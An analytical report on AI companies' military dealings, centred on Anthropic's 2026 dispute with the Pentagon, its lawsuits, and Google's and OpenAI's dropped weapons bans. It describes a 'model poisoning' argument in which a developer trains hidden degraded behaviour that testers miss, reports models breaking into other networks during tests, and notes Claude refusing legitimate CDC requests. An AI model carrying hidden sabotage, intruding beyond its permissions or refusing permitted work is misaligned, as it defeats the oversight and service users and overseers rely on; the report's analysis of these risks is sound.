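Government sales could not have paid for SpaceX's AI spending. Even if the company had earned the whole $3.9 billion in 2025 and had no costs, that would have covered less than a third of its AI spending that year. The rocket business made an operating loss of $657 million, and the AI business lost $6.4 billion. Starlink and the rest of the satellite business made $4.4 billion, and over 60 percent of their revenue came from consumers. Investors and lenders supplied much of the rest of the money.

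The government's contribution was earlier and less direct. In December 2008, when SpaceX was close to bankruptcy, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station. NASA was one of SpaceX's first buyers, much as it had been for the chipmakers. The rockets SpaceX developed for the cargo flights later launched Starlink, whose profits now help pay for data centers.

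SpaceX has since adapted Starlink's commercial satellite designs for military uses such as target tracking and missile warning through Starshield, its secure satellite network for the government. Government customers accounted for $1.25 billion of the satellite business's revenue growth in 2024, a third of the total, but only $193 million in 2025, about 5 percent. The business's government revenue fell in the first quarter of 2026.

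### SpaceX's largest AI customer

In May 2026 Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply-chain risk earlier that year, agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. The capacity is in Colossus and Colossus II, the Memphis data centers that xAI built to train Grok. The full fee comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, nearly as much as the US government paid SpaceX in all of 2025. That would be about a quarter of SpaceX's $14.6 billion in third-quarter revenue and half of its AI revenue.

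Press reports usually give the monthly fee or the length of the lease, which together imply a total of about $45 billion. But either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion, or 8 percent, is firm at any time. The short notice lets SpaceX take the capacity back for its own models, but it also means that SpaceX is borrowing and building for the long term on revenue that could end within three months.

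SpaceX's greatest financial risk is commercial. Gerut cites analysts who expect its capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028. If government sales had only held steady since 2025, they would have made up about 7 percent of third-quarter revenue. The government can still do damage far out of proportion to its share of revenue, because it also licenses SpaceX's rocket launches and radio frequencies and can bar the company from new contracts.

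### The government's dependence on SpaceX

In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the Pentagon's national security launch program, and all five American cargo and crew flights to the space station. That June, President Trump and Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder and controlling owner, quarreled in public, and Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. The contracts survived a review in which officials found that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of them, according to the Wall Street Journal.

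SpaceX has also told investors in its prospectus that it might put its own plans for data centers in orbit ahead of new government work, according to Semafor. It said this could hurt its relations with regulators and lead to lawsuits. The chipmakers similarly lost interest in Apollo once office computers became the bigger market. The Navy or the Army can hardly threaten to take its business elsewhere, because only SpaceX's rocket flies often enough.

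### Lobbying, donations and Army commissions

Lobbying is the easiest political activity to measure because companies have to report it. According to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles the reports, Lockheed Martin spent more than $12 million on federal lobbying in 2024, Palantir nearly $6 million, SpaceX about $3 million, OpenAI $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million. Relative to sales, Palantir spent about ten times as much as Lockheed. But lobbying is a poor measure of political alignment, because companies lobby to change what the government does and may spend most when they disagree with it.

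Owners and executives have given far more to political campaigns than their companies spend on lobbying. Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024, equal to decades of SpaceX's lobbying spending. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, gave $1.25 million to support Trump's 2016 campaign and $15 million to support JD Vance's 2022 Senate campaign.

Companies with little defense revenue have also given heavily. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports Trump. At that point the Pentagon had committed about $2 million to OpenAI under its first large agreement. Brockman also backed Leading the Future, a group that started with over $100 million in pledges to oppose state regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group on the other side of that dispute.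 Regulation affects these companies' business far more than their Pentagon contracts do, and it explains the donations better.

In June 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army on technology and on recruiting people with technical skills. The Army said they would have no part in decisions about their own companies' contracts.

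Even with that rule, the officers can learn what the Army wants before competitors do, and they owe a duty of loyalty to their employers' customer. It is harder to show that the commissions influenced a particular sale. The Pentagon announced its $200 million agreement with OpenAI only days after Weil took his oath, but such agreements take months to negotiate. Sankar's company had already been selling to the Army for well over a decade.

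Close ties to the government can also reduce a company's sales. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that customers might see it as "closely aligned with the U.S. government or military", and that this could put off foreign governments and businesses, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). Palantir's revenue from abroad grew by about a quarter in the year to September 2026, while its American revenue more than doubled. Palantir attributes the gap to stronger demand for AI in the United States, but the figures are also consistent with its government ties putting off foreign customers.

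### Contracts or convictions first

The convictions of Palantir's founders predate its sales to the government. Thiel, Alex Karp, now its chief executive, and others founded the company in 2003 to apply methods for catching online fraud to the search for terrorists, and the CIA's venture capital fund was an early investor. Karp's support for the military has been much steadier than his choice of party. He supported Democratic presidential candidates as late as 2024 and defended the company's military work under presidents of both parties. In a 2023 essay in the New York Times, he argued against pausing the development of military AI because America's adversaries would not pause.

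NASA and the Air Force were major SpaceX customers under Presidents Bush and Obama, long before Musk became a leading Republican donor. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 to be allowed to compete for its launches. The government's share of SpaceX's revenue was falling as Musk moved toward Trump, so growing dependence on government revenue cannot explain the move. Musk had other reasons, including his views on immigration and free speech and several federal investigations of his companies.

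Neither company's history shows it changing its politics because it came to need defense money. Thomas Watson of IBM also supported Roosevelt before IBM had much government business. Still, contracts can keep a company loyal after it has become loyal for other reasons. Karp's shareholders know it would be expensive for him to decide that the Pentagon was wrong about something.

### The two firms' safety commitments

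Palantir has never promised to keep its software out of weapons. Its main restriction is on who may buy the software. Before its 2020 stock listing, the company told investors that it would not work with the Chinese Communist Party. Other customers can set rules on who may see which data and keep records of what each user did. These controls resemble the requirements for the Orange Book's lower grades.

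In one small case, the Army demanded more security from such controls than its suppliers had delivered. Breaking Defense reported on an internal memo of September 2025 about a prototype battlefield network that the defense company Anduril was building with Palantir and others. The Army's technology officer for the project called the prototype "very high risk" because the Army could not control who saw what or check what users were doing. Palantir replied that nobody had found a vulnerability in its own platform, and Army officials said the team had quickly dealt with the problems.

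Karp defends Palantir's position by arguing that elected governments should decide how to use force and that Silicon Valley engineers have no standing to overrule them. When critics objected to Palantir's work for Israel and for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), he told investors in November 2025, "I don’t know why this is all controversial". His argument is strongest against a company that wants to write its own rules of war, but it is weaker when the law does not yet address what the software can do, and voters can't judge a targeting system whose workings are secret.

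xAI did make safety commitments before SpaceX bought it. Its risk management framework of August 2025 described safeguards against helping anyone build biological or chemical weapons, and set a limit on how often its models could lie in a standard test. The limit was one answer in two, so a model could pass while lying almost half the time. Musk also signed a public pledge in 2018 not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that SpaceX and xAI were competing in a Pentagon contest for drone swarms that follow spoken orders. The same month xAI accepted "any lawful use" terms for Grok on classified networks, according to Axios.

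This looks like the predicted loosening of safety commitments, but the Pentagon's agreement with xAI had a ceiling of $200 million, only about 1 percent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Musk has said that he builds AI because others will build it anyway and that a "truth-seeking" model is the safest kind. His position on regulation has been mixed. In 2024 he supported a California bill, which OpenAI opposed, that would have required safety testing of the largest models. xAI later sued the state over a different law on disclosing training data.

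## Anthropic's refusal and its exclusion from Pentagon work

Anthropic refused "any lawful use" terms in the same month that xAI accepted them. Both companies, along with Google and OpenAI, had signed agreements with the Pentagon the previous summer, and only Anthropic was later excluded from Pentagon work. Emails, draft terms and sworn statements about revenue then became public through its lawsuits against the government. The evidence about what the Pentagon asked for, and what refusing cost, is therefore better for Anthropic than for any other AI company.

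### What the four companies agreed to in July 2025

Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained through a lawsuit, though the government had blacked out much of the text. All four companies agreed to build prototypes of AI tools for the armed forces, for uses from logistics and intelligence to combat.

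Under a clause common to all four agreements, the companies would advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and brief it on their models' performance and the direction of the technology. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data from military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. Company engineers and policy experts would also join tabletop exercises, in which players work through an imagined crisis. The aim was "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A company that refines its models this way starts to build around its customer's needs, as IBM did with SAGE, and this can happen long before the customer has paid much.

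The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models so that the Pentagon would not be caught unprepared, a safety requirement few commercial customers would think to make. Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who had criticized the speed of these agreements, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest because the companies would be judging their own products. She wanted independent assessments instead, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests. Her objection is strong because the Pentagon has few people to check such forecasts.

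### Two exceptions

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, which it accessed through other contractors' platforms. Judge Rita Lin set out this largely undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving the company a Top Secret clearance.

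Anthropic's rules for these customers were already looser than its rules for the public. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but they had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The ban existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see what the Pentagon typed into the model.

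In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform for generative AI. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them, but not the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. The Intercept reports that the talks broke down over a follow-up agreement for classified networks instead, so the negotiations may have covered both. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every contract through which the department buys AI services.

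Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had a different reason for each exception. He thought current models made too many mistakes to be trusted with autonomous weapons, an objection that would lapse if they became reliable enough. His objection to mass surveillance concerned the law, so more reliable models would not resolve it. For example, an agency might lawfully hold location records, purchases and public posts for 100 million people. It has never had the staff to read them, so there has been little need for a law to stop it from compiling a file on each person. A model could compile those files in days without anyone breaking a rule. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that AI changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address."

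Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher on military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that such red lines looked doubtful when the companies had already signed contracts to build "autonomous systems". The criticism is only partly fair to Anthropic. Its terms for military users had always banned lethal autonomous warfare, and an autonomous system need not be lethal. It can be a drone that flies itself back to base. But Anthropic had accepted a contract whose stated aims came close to one of its prohibitions, and had relied on a clause it could not enforce to prevent a breach.

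### The deadline of February 27

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. According to the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with it. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. The two threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to military systems and the other as essential to them.

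Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. At 5:14 p.m. Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." The Pentagon reportedly completed its agreement with OpenAI for classified networks the same day.

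Anthropic responded within hours in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. It said the government had never before publicly applied the designation to an American company, and that by law the designation could affect only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. It also said that, to its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, gave the reasons for the designation afterward, in a four-page memorandum he wrote on March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That same morning Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

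Anthropic and the Pentagon did not reach an agreement. The press had meanwhile published an internal message in which Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologized for the message's tone and offered to keep supplying the Pentagon at nominal cost until the Pentagon had moved to other models. Within days, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

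### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws at once, and challenges to them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. Its *Petition for Review* (2026) went straight to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, as the newer law requires, and its challenge under the older law went to Lin's court in California.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
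|---|---|---|
| Danger the law addresses | Sabotage or subversion of a national security system by "an adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation of information technology by "any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | March 26: court suspends the designation | April 8: court refuses to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | August 27: court finds the designation unlawful | September 25: court upholds the exclusion, 2–1 |

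Both laws let the Pentagon keep a supplier out of certain purchases, including as a subcontractor, but neither lets it forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with that supplier. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the part of his post that forbade this.

### The government's case

Michael began his memorandum with the question of who decides how the military fights. He argued that the law already limits the armed forces, and that a supplier that adds further limits gives itself an "operational veto". Alex Karp of Palantir makes much the same argument for leaving such decisions to elected governments. Michael also said that Anthropic had asked for a part in approving operations. He cited a meeting on December 4, 2025, where he said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans.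 A commander with minutes to act has good reason to object to that. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the two bans.

The government made two versions of its most distinctive argument, that a supplier able to alter its own model is itself a risk. In the memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a war. He was mistaken about how the technology works. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, the model does not change, and Anthropic has no access to it to alter it or turn it off. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence against this, and by the summer it no longer argued the point.

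Its later version, "model poisoning", does not depend on remote access:

1. Nobody can tell everything a language model will do by examining it.
2. The developer trains every new version, so it could build in a hidden behavior, such as worse answers whenever a request resembles surveillance.
3. Testers might miss it, because they can try only some of the possible requests.
4. The Pentagon therefore has to trust the developer's intentions.
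5. Anthropic had refused lawful uses, criticized the department in the press and, through one executive, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.
6. The Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic, so each new version of Claude was a risk.

The first four steps are sound, but they apply to every AI company, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The case against Anthropic in particular therefore depends entirely on the fifth step, which is weak evidence of sabotage. A company that planned to corrupt its models in secret would have done better to sign the contract and say nothing. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the operation.

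A milder form of the argument does not require the developer to have bad intentions. Training affects how a model treats borderline requests, and the developer's views affect the training. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An officer whose model refuses a request during an operation has the same difficulty whether or not the developer intended it. Judge Gregory Katsas raised this problem at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, saying "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The risk of refusals is a good reason to test a model more thoroughly or buy a different one, but a much weaker reason to apply a law against sabotage.

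Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defended the Pentagon on grounds closer to the milder argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful military uses. He also filed the only outside brief supporting the government at the D.C. Circuit, while fifteen supported Anthropic, including one signed by former service secretaries and retired officers and another by employees of OpenAI and Google.

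### Anthropic's case

Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It said that its exceptions covered broad types of use and gave it no say in particular operations. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In court, Anthropic argued that Congress wrote the laws to stop covert attacks by hostile parties, and that a company that states its terms openly is not making such an attack. It also argued that the government was punishing it for speaking out.

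Whether such a refusal amounts to a veto depends largely on how many other suppliers there are. If only one company could provide a usable model, its contract terms would in practice set limits on the armed forces that no voter had approved. Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors suggests that this was not the case. The harder objection to Anthropic's position is that a private company would be interpreting terms such as "mass surveillance", on which reasonable people differ, with no court or legislature to appeal to. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere, and Lin also held that it was free to do so.

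### Opposite rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond before imposing the penalties. She relied mainly on the government's own conduct as evidence of motive. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance" in the same posts that announced its punishment. Michael had kept negotiating after he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, and officials were soon discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, a new model Anthropic was offering for cybersecurity.

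The California court also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps meant to prevent misuse of the 2010 law. The secretary must determine that no less intrusive measure would do and explain this to Congress, but his letters contained no such explanation. The department's own rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The one it used was instead written by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic for the department, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers in ordering all agencies to drop it.

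The judges in Washington had been more cautious from the start, and in April they declined to suspend the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. That war, with Iran, had begun the day after Hegseth's post.

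On September 25, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Katsas writing the opinion. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk of the kind the 2018 law covers. They also held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, and that he had not violated the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice.

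The two rulings conflict on the constitutional question but can both take effect because they concern different laws. Under the September ruling, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, including the systems that contractors build for it. The August ruling went against the wider measures that threatened most of Anthropic's business, namely the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commerce between Anthropic and military contractors.

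On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct now count as a supply-chain risk and that contractors can be less certain where they stand.

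By late November the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. The exclusion remains in force while the judges decide.

### How quickly the Pentagon moved off Claude

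The military kept using Claude at first. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that U.S. Central Command had used it in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to The Intercept. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. His answer fits the technical facts Anthropic gave the court. Anthropic's contract could forbid a use, but the company could not find out whether a forbidden use had taken place.

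By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). The move took about three and a half months, during a war. The two-thirds figure is the department's own, and the remaining work may be the hardest to move. Even so, it supports the finding by Palantir's customers that AI models are much easier to replace than the software around them, and the Pentagon's heavy reliance on Claude did little to protect Anthropic.

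Parts of the government continued to deal with Anthropic. According to news reports from the spring cited in Lin's ruling, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were beginning to use Mythos. Anthropic was also discussing the model with the White House. Although the defense secretary had called Anthropic a danger, agencies could evidently still work with it if they needed its capabilities badly enough.

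### Revenue and the contract ceiling

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement ran for two years, so if the department had spent the full $200 million evenly, it would have paid $25 million a quarter. The table compares this with the company's revenue, using figures from its stock market filing reported in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Revenue for the first quarter of 2026 is the half-year total minus the second quarter.

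| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue ($ million) | Share if the Pentagon paid $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 1,382 | 1.8% |
| January–March 2026 | 4,731 | 0.5% |
| April–June 2026 | 11,555 | 0.2% |
| July–September 2026 | 16,956 | 0.15% |

These figures are upper limits for the agreement, and the true share was probably much smaller. Under OpenAI's agreement of the same size, the Pentagon had committed only 1 percent of the ceiling by the spring of 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $200 million about every 26 hours. Anthropic did not depend on the agreement under any version of this calculation, and it gave the agreement up without visible strain.

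Beyond the agreement, Anthropic sold Claude to the Pentagon through other contractors and to defense firms for their own use. In a sworn statement, an Anthropic executive estimated that the full set of measures would cut revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent and reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Taken literally, that is at least $2 billion, or ten times the contract's ceiling.

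Anthropic made the estimate while asking a court for protection, so it had a reason to estimate high. Smaller losses are better documented. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them, and law firms advised military contractors to reconsider their dealings with the company. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, ordered Anthropic to stop work.

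Hegseth's ban on commerce with military contractors could have done far more damage than any of this, because it threatened Anthropic's suppliers as well as its customers. Google and Amazon each own more than 10 percent of the company, and both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Anthropic also trains and runs its models in other companies' data centers, and by November it had promised to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud alone. Read literally, Hegseth's post would have made Google and Amazon choose between doing business with Anthropic and with the US military. Nobody enforced the ban, and the California court suspended it on March 26, less than a month after he posted it.

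Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than twelve times what it had been a year earlier. The government cited this growth as evidence that the designation had done no real harm. Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the main measures before they could take full effect. The growth does suggest that the stigma alone did not put off most customers, but it is weak evidence of what a boycott in force would have done.

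The company could not easily absorb such a loss. In the third quarter it spent heavily on computing capacity rented at short notice and made an operating loss of $567 million. If revenue had been 10 percent lower and costs the same, the operating loss would have been about $2.3 billion.

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the dispute could cause "material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that customers might delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts, whichever side wins in court. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus because shareholders can sue over one they omit. The warnings show that Anthropic thinks the threat remains, but they include no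 estimate of the losses.

### The revised Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic changed its best-known safety commitment on February 24, 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, lists the dangerous abilities it tests its models for and the protections it must have in place once a model has them. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to stop training more capable models if those protections were not ready. In the new version, Anthropic no longer promised to stop on its own while competitors continued, and it put more weight on publishing its safety plans and risk assessments.

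Anthropic gave up a safety promise in the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum, as the chain of claims predicts, but there is little evidence beyond the timing that the two were linked. Lin's account of three months of emails between Amodei and Michael describes arguments about use restrictions and no discussion of when Anthropic should stop training. The Pentagon also had little to gain from the change, since the policy did not limit what it could do with Claude. Two days after the change, Anthropic refused the one thing that Hegseth had asked for. A company weakening its commitments to please the Pentagon would have started with the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

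Anthropic said that stopping alone would not make anyone safer if less careful developers kept going. This is an argument about competition, which put far more pressure on the company than an agreement worth at most 0.5 percent of its revenue that quarter. An indirect link is still possible. The administration ridiculed safety concerns, which Hegseth called "utopian idealism" in January, and this gave Anthropic less reason to hope for rules that would also bind its rivals. The promise to stop made more sense when such rules seemed likely. No public document shows that this affected the decision.

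The policy still has thresholds that matter. In a November 2 filing, Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, and in an amended filing on November 10 it said it had met it.

Military customers had a clearer effect on Anthropic's use restrictions. The company wrote looser rules for national security users than for the public, and during the negotiations it offered to give up most of the remaining restrictions. It did this while its Pentagon agreement was worth at most 1 or 2 percent of its revenue. Amodei says he wants the United States to have better military AI than its adversaries, so conviction may explain these concessions as well as money does. Anthropic was prepared to lose the Pentagon as a customer over the two restrictions he kept.

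### The export-control order of June 2026

The government soon showed that it could also hurt Anthropic outside procurement. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export restrictions on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls usually stop a company from selling abroad, but Anthropic turned the models off for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Its senior technical staff went to Washington that weekend to argue against the order. The order was issued on June 12 and the models returned on July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

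For nearly three weeks, Anthropic could not sell its best products to anyone. Losing the Pentagon agreement had cost it at most a fraction of 1 percent of its revenue. The Commerce Department would have had the same power over Anthropic even if the company had never sold Claude to the military. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the government could block its sales again.

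## How Google and OpenAI gave up their bans on military work

Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer over two exceptions to terms that otherwise allowed almost any use. Google and OpenAI had once promised much stricter limits. OpenAI banned all military use of its models, and Google left a Pentagon project and pledged not to build AI for weapons. Both had dropped those promises by February 2025, and by the end of April 2026 both had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose on classified networks. Neither company needed the money, so their history is a test of whether companies weaken their commitments even when they don't depend on military revenue.

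### Google's pledge of 2018

In 2017, Google joined Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to find objects in drone video. According to internal emails that later leaked, the contract was initially worth $15 million and was projected to grow to $250 million a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about $111 billion in revenue in 2017, so even the higher figure would have been only about 0.2 percent of it.

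Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in 2018, and several resigned. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google's leaders resisted at first and then decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018 the company published AI principles that included a list of "Applications we will not pursue". Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", but said it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas.

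That October Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won anyway. Even at its maximum value, the contract would have added less than 1 percent a year to Alphabet's revenue, so Google gave up little revenue by following its principles.

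DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had made stricter promises. Google agreed at the time of the purchase that the military would not use DeepMind's technology. In 2018 DeepMind and its co-founders, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, also signed it.

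### How Google dropped the pledge

Google was soon selling to the Pentagon again. In 2022 it became one of the four providers on the joint cloud contract that replaced JEDI. The published total of $3.9 billion in orders is not broken down by provider. Even if Google had received all of it, that would be about $1 billion a year, or roughly 0.3 percent of Alphabet's 2025 revenue.

On February 4, 2025, Google announced new AI principles in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. They dropped the list of applications Google would not pursue, including its promises on weapons and surveillance. When an interviewer later asked Hassabis whether he had compromised, he answered that the world had become "a much more dangerous place" and that nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win. He also said that working with governments helps Google work with regulated industries such as banking and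 health care. Military work may therefore have been worth more to Google as a way to win customers in those industries than for the revenue it brought in directly.

Hassabis maintained that Google's principles had not changed, because the company had always weighed benefits against harms. Turner (2026), a research scientist who resigned over Google's later Pentagon agreement, objects in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that a company commits to principles in advance so that it can't talk itself out of them later. Turner is right that the change weakened the promise, because outsiders could check what Google sold against a list of forbidden uses but cannot check how its managers weigh benefits and harms in private.

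Google's internal review could still stop a project. In early 2026 the company was among the successful entrants in the Pentagon's $100 million drone-swarm contest. It withdrew on February 11 after an ethics review, according to records that Bloomberg saw, but told the government that it lacked the resources.

### Google's agreement of April 2026

By then Google was supplying Gemini, its main AI model, to the Pentagon's three million staff for use on unclassified systems. On April 27, 2026, it amended its contract to cover classified work, as Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported the next day. The amendment allows use for "any lawful government purpose".

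The contract's limits on that permission are weak. According to the wording in The Next Web, the parties agree that the system is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and "should not be used for" either, unless people properly supervise it. "Should not" expresses an expectation, and legal experts told Fortune that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to meet it. Google has no right to veto lawful operations and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, reads this to mean that Google has to remove any filter that blocks something lawful the government wants to do.

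About 600 employees had signed a letter against the agreement before Google signed it, and the number later rose to around a thousand, but this time the protest failed. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Fortune that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry. Another employee said that many colleagues did not know about the agreement because Google had never announced it internally.

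Turner had spent two months trying to prevent it. He wrote a 25-page alternative that would have required a person to control each use of force and barred the use of Gemini to turn bulk data into files on people nobody had reason to investigate. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but Turner never received their assessment. Senior managers assured him that Google would not accept "all lawful use" terms. Turner admits that his account of private conversations cannot be verified, but Google did sign the contract he had warned about.

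Turner quotes a March 2026 New York Times report in which people familiar with the talks said that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven. A legal brief supporting Anthropic, signed by Dean and other Google researchers, added to their doubts. The Pentagon therefore wanted proof that Google would not withdraw again, which gave Google a reason to accept looser terms than a supplier without that history would.

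### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy forbade "military and warfare" uses. But Microsoft had a license to OpenAI's models and offered them through its cloud service, Azure, under different policies. TechRadar reports that, according to several OpenAI employees, the Pentagon used the models through Azure while the ban was in force.

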